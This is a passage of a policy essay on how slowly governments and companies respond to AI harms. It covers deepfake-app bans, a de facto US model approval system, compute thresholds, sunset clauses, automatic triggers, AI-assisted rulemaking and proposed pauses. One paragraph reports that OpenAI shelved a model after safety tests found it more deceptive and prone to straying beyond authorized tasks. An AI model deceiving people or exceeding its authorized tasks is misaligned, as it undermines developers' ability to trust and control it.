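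For the victims, however, the response was slow. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in June 2019, almost seven and a half years before the ban applied. The process barely moved while similar apps spread, and the Grok scandal sped up only the final stage.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

Companies can act before any government does, because they see the results of their own tests first. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to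 authorized tasks.

The public therefore never used the model, whereas Fable had been available for three days when the government stepped in. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have overruled the result. It was also slow to report the Medicare breach, so it does not always act quickly on what it knows. A company also has little reason to look for harms that only appear across a whole economy. Tests before release could show whether a model deceives its users, but not that accounting firms were about to stop hiring juniors.

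### What made fast action possible

In each of the government cases, a visible event made the problem hard to ignore, and officials knew whom to regulate or pay. They also had a legal tool they could use or quickly adapt, and few people who could have stopped them tried for long.

A crisis saves time because it helps a legislature recognize a problem sooner and persuades it to put other business aside. Congress had no statute ready in 2008 or 2020, but it could pass a spending law in days and send the money through banks, state agencies and the tax system. It did not have to wait for technical standards, whereas the EU did for its rules on high-risk AI.

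Opposition slows a government only if the opponents can block it. Many people objected to the order against Anthropic, but the Commerce Department did not need their approval. In 2008, opponents of the bank rescue had a majority in the House until enough of them changed their minds.

Opponents can sometimes block a measure even after a shocking event. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 senators supported a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers, but it needed 60 votes and failed. The shooting drew at least as much attention as the Grok scandal, and the proposal was ready. A study that included only fast responses would miss cases like this and exaggerate the effect of crises.

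### What haste costs

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic led to a system of government approval that no law had established. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had set up a voluntary programme for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release, and had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. After the Commerce Department's order ten days later, refusing to take part looked risky. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it more widely.

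People with quite different politics describe this as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

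The government had reportedly completed the programme's detailed framework in August, but had still not published it by 13 October, when the legal website Lawfare ran another article by Conner, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It is also unclear whether a participating company may share its models with other governments. Without knowing the criteria, developers cannot design models to meet them, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

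Secret criteria also make favouritism easier. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a rival's, or who gives one political party early access before an election. Conner does not present evidence that either has happened. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and set out in statute.

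Supporters of quick action can reply that the order lasted only 18 days. If the danger had been serious, preventing it would have justified a short interruption, and since the order was apparently unnecessary or soon became so, the government could withdraw it. Slow procedures do not guarantee that mistakes get corrected either, since OSHA left most of its early safety standards unrevised for decades. This is a good argument for making emergency measures temporary, but a weaker one for the approval system, which outlasted the order and has no published end date.

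The EU's ban received more public debate, but acting quickly left gaps there too. ComplexDiscovery reports that rights groups criticised the Omnibus for going through without the usual impact assessment. By the Parliament's final vote in June, only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban began to apply, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the ban.

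### Whether a sudden incident can help with slow harms

Slow-onset harms rarely meet the conditions for fast action. When accounting firms stop hiring juniors, no single event draws attention to the change, and thousands of firms share the responsibility. A government could quickly pay for training places, so the lack of a legal tool is probably not the main obstacle. Such a measure may meet little opposition at first, but it would also have few supporters because hardly anyone has noticed the problem.

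Market concentration comes closer to meeting the conditions. The dominant company is easy to identify, and competition authorities already have powers over it. But its lead may grow without any crisis, and it can afford to fight a case for years. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe meets almost none of the conditions, since it involves many institutions and might eventually weaken the people who would demand a response.

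A sudden incident can lead to rules that address more than the problem behind it. In 1962 a US bill to regulate medicines more strictly was in trouble in Congress. That July, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide, which a US regulator had refused to approve, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed a strengthened bill within three months. The problem with thalidomide was its safety, but the law also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The incident prompted Congress to act on ineffective medicines, a less dramatic problem that senators had been investigating since 1959.

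The financial crisis had a similar effect, but more slowly. In July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, Congress set up a council to watch for risks that build up gradually across the financial system, and an office to collect data for it. By then, millions of Americans had lost their jobs or homes.

An AI incident, such as a serious hack by an AI agent, could help in the same way. Legislators might respond with a law on how companies test and contain their models. The same law could require large employers to report which tasks they have handed over to AI, which would give officials better information about junior hiring. But a hack gives legislators no particular reason to think about accounting jobs, so someone would have to persuade them to include the reporting requirement.

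The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act by the end of July, creating a new regulator for the auditors of public companies. The final votes were 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

If a large company collapsed because its auditors had relied on AI and missed a fraud, Congress might act just as fast and require audit firms to train more people. But the auditors' failure would itself be a result of lost expertise. In the accountants' story, experienced people can still catch the AI's serious mistakes during the first several years, so a scandal is most likely after many of them have retired. Even if Congress then passed a law within eight months, the firms might have too few experienced accountants left to do the training.

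## Ways to shorten the delay or slow the technology

A government could prepare before a scandal by writing rules that can take effect or change without a new law, or it could try to slow AI down. Most of these proposals affect only one part of the response time. Faster drafting, for example, would not shorten the time it takes to notice a harm.

| Proposal | Delay it mainly shortens | What must exist first |
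|---|---|---|
| Codes of practice | Implementation | A reason for companies to sign |
| Agency power to update a threshold | Decision, when a rule needs changing | A statute that grants the power |
| Sunset and review clauses | Decision, when a rule needs changing | A statute with such a clause |
| Automatic triggers | Recognition and decision | Regular data and an agreed threshold |
| Automatic funds for workers | Implementation | Money, and rules on who qualifies |
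| AI that helps officials write rules | Decision | Staff who can check its work |
| A pause or ban | None, because it delays the harm instead | Usually a new statute |

### Codes of practice

Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that courts cannot directly enforce. Officials and companies can write them without a vote in the legislature. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant recalls that 15 years earlier people insisted only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

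Soft law works better when someone outside the programme penalises those who ignore it. For example, leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards, so ignoring the standards can damage a career. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

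The EU's AI Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose models in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission offers companies that sign the code simpler compliance and focuses its checks on whether they follow it. Work on the code ran from September 2024 to July 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code was due in May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but it still appeared about three weeks before the duties began. By comparison, the first technical standard for high-risk AI took 41 months.

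The code took little time to write, partly because the EU had already spent 39 months agreeing on the law behind it. That law also applies to companies that refuse to sign the code, so Meta, which refused, still has to meet the same duties in some other way.

Companies' own safety policies are easier to weaken. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025, but most efforts to manage AI's risks remain voluntary. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

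A voluntary code would probably do little for junior accountants. Marchant acknowledges that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. An accounting firm that keeps training juniors pays for years of training, and a competitor that hasn't signed the code can then hire the people it trained.

### Thresholds that an agency can update

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations is

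*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, slightly too few to reach the threshold.

Once trained, a model with *N* parameters uses roughly 2 × *N* calculations for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 10^14 calculations for a 500-token answer and 10^16 for a 50,000-token answer. None of this extra reasoning counts towards a threshold based on training compute.

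More efficient training also weakens the threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year, three years later a developer could match a model trained exactly at the threshold using an eighth of the computing power. Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models, so more models pass the threshold. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, complain that thresholds intended for a few exceptional models will eventually cover ordinary ones. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

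Article 51 of the final AI Act lets the Commission update the Act's threshold through a delegated act, although Reuel and Undheim criticise the Act for having no way to do so. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations. A state department recommends updates each year, but only the legislature can make them.

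Some laws set thresholds that adjust automatically. American companies must notify the government before large mergers, and in 2000 Congress tied the minimum deal size for this requirement to the size of the economy. The minimum rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without another vote. This works because people accept the official figures for national income. AI has no comparable measure, since even a model's score on a single test can depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the model.

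Rules that are easy to update can also be easy to abolish. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and told the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. The department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

### Sunset, sunrise and review clauses

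A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses for AI laws because supporters must then show that a law works. They also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the government is ready to enforce it, and required reviews of a law's effects.

A sunset clause can force lawmakers to debate a law again, but they can then make the law permanent, which removes the guarantee of any further debate. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 of its surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension and a long debate, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

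Sunset clauses could be risky for laws against slow harms. If a law keeps accounting firms training juniors, legislators may see no shortage and conclude that the law is unnecessary. With a five-year sunset, supporters would have to win at least two renewals during the 15 years that the harm would otherwise take to develop, and opponents could end the law by blocking any one of them.

Review clauses depend on agencies having the time and staff to do the reviews. The US Environmental Protection Agency must review its ozone limit every five years. But after revising the limit in 1997, it did not finish the next review until 2008, and only after health and environmental groups had sued over the delay.

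The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained a form of sunrise clause. High-risk duties would have started once the technical standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law fixes those dates as the start. A flexible start would have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to prolong work on the standards, which their own experts help write. But with fixed dates, the duties may begin before the standards are ready.

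Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will often write adaptive laws. Such laws would require them to fund evaluations and sometimes admit mistakes, whereas voters tend to reward visible action.

### Triggers and automatic funds

Liu proposes that governments decide in advance what they will do if AI disrupts a particular kind of work. Large employers would regularly report which tasks they had automated and how workers' hours had changed. Crossing a threshold would trigger measures such as advance notice to workers, retraining that employers help pay for, or a faster competition review.

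In Liu's example of warehouse robots, a review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu chose these numbers only as an illustration, and they would work badly for a slow harm. A 9% fall every year would cut workers' hours by 38% over five years without triggering a review. A second threshold for the total fall over several years would solve this.

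A US programme that dates from 1970 had a similar flaw. It automatically extends unemployment benefits in a state when the state's unemployment is high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as rising, and states were about to lose the extra benefits. In December 2010 Congress let them compare unemployment with the previous three years instead.

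A trigger could shorten the delay by several years in the case of the accountants. Suppose a law released money for trainee posts after two years of unusually low junior hiring, and payments took another six months. The response would take two and a half years instead of eight. It would still come in time even if mid-career accountants left early and the harm became entrenched after four and a half years. The government would have to pass the law and start collecting the data before hiring fell.

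Junior hiring might fall because of high interest rates, in which case the money for extra trainee posts would go to a problem that AI had not caused. That would be a fairly cheap mistake, but automatically banning AI from accounting would be a much more serious one. Triggers are therefore better suited to modest measures that a government can easily reverse.

Liu also proposes permanent funds for workers in exposed industries, which employers would pay into before any disruption. The funds could support retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Sweden has had a similar system since the 1970s. Employers covered by collective agreements pay a small share of their wage bill to job security councils, which start helping workers when they receive notice. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in 2015 that about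 85% of laid-off workers in Sweden had a new job within a year, though the councils were only one possible reason. This kind of support would not reach graduates whom no firm ever hired, so a fund for the accountants would also have to pay for trainee posts.

### Using AI to write and review rules

Governments already use AI for some of the slow work of making policy. A British tool called Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes, a job that can take months by hand. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours for £240, and experts then took 22 hours to check the results, according to PublicTechnology. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that Consult's results matched those of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

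Consult has supported 38 consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government, which plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. Britain holds about 500 consultations a year, so most still don't use it. Demand exceeds capacity, and departments have to join a waiting list, according to the government's *Consult* page (2026).

The tool sped up only one step. The public had about eight weeks to respond to the water review, and AI does not shorten the time people need to read a proposal and decide what they think. Ministers accepted the review's recommendation to abolish the regulator, Ofwat, but still needed a new law to do it.

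The US Transportation Department wants to use AI to write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials hoped to go from an idea to a full draft ready for White House review within 30 days. The department's top lawyer said that Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. In a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule, but one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

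Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that an agency should use AI only as fast as its staff can properly review the output. An agency lawyer can check whether a draft rule fits one court ruling, but would struggle to confirm that it fits every relevant ruling. The Transportation Department is less able to do such checks than it used to be because it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

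Agencies could lose more time to AI's errors than they save by using it. US courts can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment, so an agency whose AI missed one unusual objection among thousands could have to start again. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former officials warn that courts may overturn actions that relied on AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling notes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI. This makes improper use harder to challenge, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the technology works.

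AI may help more with routine decisions under existing rules. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said AI was taking months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Larger claims are mostly forecasts. The United Arab Emirates expects AI to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, a figure The Express Tribune attributes to internal projections. The country also has no elected legislature that can block a law, so its government already has less bargaining to do.

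AI can do much less to speed up bargaining, which took up much of the time the EU spent on the AI Act. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports a similar problem in the US judiciary, where officials are close to shelving a project to write rules on AI because of objections from lawyers and judges.

If drafting takes six months of an eight-year response and AI makes it instant, the response still takes seven and a half years, so the government acts only about 1.07 times as fast. In the earlier example, where AI made a harm develop ten times faster, the government had to become more than 2.67 times as fast to act in time.

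AI could also create more work for agencies. Opponents can use it to write thousands of detailed objections, and someone has to consider each one. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications without improving their decisions.

Recognizing harms sooner might shorten the delay the most. An AI system could compare job advertisements and payroll records every month and alert officials when firms stopped hiring juniors in an occupation. But governments would first need access to the data, and they would still have to work out whether AI was the cause.

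### Slowing AI down

Slowing AI would give institutions more time to respond, but it would not make them faster. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems that are far more capable than people or have certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) argues that the ban is too broad. It also reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

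Earlier calls for a pause relied on companies to cooperate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused.

A voluntary pause has worked in biology. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied, and at a conference in February 1975 they agreed on safety conditions for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. The biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and many depended on the same public funder.

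The best argument for slowing AI is that it gives governments more time to respond to many harms at once, including ones nobody has foreseen. A pause would also apply to only the few companies that train the most capable models, whereas a rule on hiring junior accountants, for example, would have to cover thousands of firms.

However, a pause on new models does not stop firms from adopting existing ones. Most workers still use AI little or not at all, so use could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving. If today's models can already do routine checking, a ban on superintelligence will not save the junior posts. A pause would help the accountants more if it came before firms could rely on AI for this work.

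A pause also has to be long enough. If a harm becomes entrenched after six years and a response takes eight, the pause has to delay the harm by more than two years. A six-month pause would be enough only if the government also used it to speed up its response by more than a year and a half.

A ban has to get through the same slow legislature as any other AI law. If Congress could agree quickly on a ban, it could probably also agree on milder measures. A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere, and a treaty could take many years, as the Montreal Protocol did.

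### Arguments for slow lawmaking

Some legal scholars think that slow lawmaking is often an advantage. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) bases this argument on the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that can build a factory now or later has a real option, and waiting is valuable because the company may learn whether it needs the factory. Legislators can similarly pass a law now or wait for better evidence. Rinehart adds that existing law provides some protection while they wait.

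A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is causing a serious harm. A law passed now has a benefit of 100 if the harm is real and a loss of 80 if it isn't. If legislators wait a year, they will know whether the harm is real, but the law's benefit will fall to 80.

| Choice | Result if the harm is real | Result if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
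| Pass a permanent law now | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Pass a law that expires after a year unless renewed | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Wait a year, but the harm becomes entrenched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, waiting is better than a permanent law because legislators avoid a serious mistake. But waiting helps only if they learn something and can still act on it. They can't act usefully if the harm becomes entrenched during the year, and they are likely to learn nothing about a slow harm if nobody collects the data. A temporary law does as well as waiting here, provided legislators let it expire if the harm turns out not to exist.

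Bad laws often last. Dickinson and Frazier point to a California rule on furniture flammability, which effectively became a national standard and led manufacturers to add potentially toxic flame retardants. California adopted it in 1975 and did not replace it until 2013.

*Law Proofing the Future* uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as a warning about acting early. Congress wrote the law to stop hackers from breaking into important computers, but a 1996 amendment extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors could then argue that an employee who broke an employer's rules on computer use had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in 2021, 35 years after the law passed. But the harm also came from broad wording and slow correction, so the example supports regular reviews as well.

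Haste can also give companies more influence. In 2018 California's legislators passed a privacy law within a week of its introduction to head off a public vote on a stricter one. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that they relied partly on wording from lobbyists, and that the law gave people significant new rights but was easier for large companies to comply with than for small ones. Californians voted to strengthen it in 2020.

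There is also a democratic argument for taking time. In his 1997 essay *What Time Is It?*, the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued that democratic politics is necessarily slower than the economy and popular culture, because people with different interests need time to deliberate and reach agreement. A government that kept up with every new product would leave most citizens out of its decisions.

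William Scheuerman, another political theorist, argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that rapid change shifts power from legislatures to presidents and their officials, who can act faster. The order against Anthropic's models and the approval system that followed without a vote in Congress both fit this account. Scheuerman looked for reforms that would help legislatures cope with faster change, and did not conclude that they should simply remain slow.

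Deliberation, however, requires that citizens still have something to decide. If accounting firms stop training juniors while legislators debate the matter, the firms may settle it before the vote. Much of the delay also passes without any deliberation, because nobody has noticed a harm or because a bill is sitting in a committee that never discusses it. Collecting better data would shorten this part of the delay without reducing the time for debate. Legislators could also debate a trigger for trainee funding at length before junior hiring falls, so that officials could release the money within months when it does.
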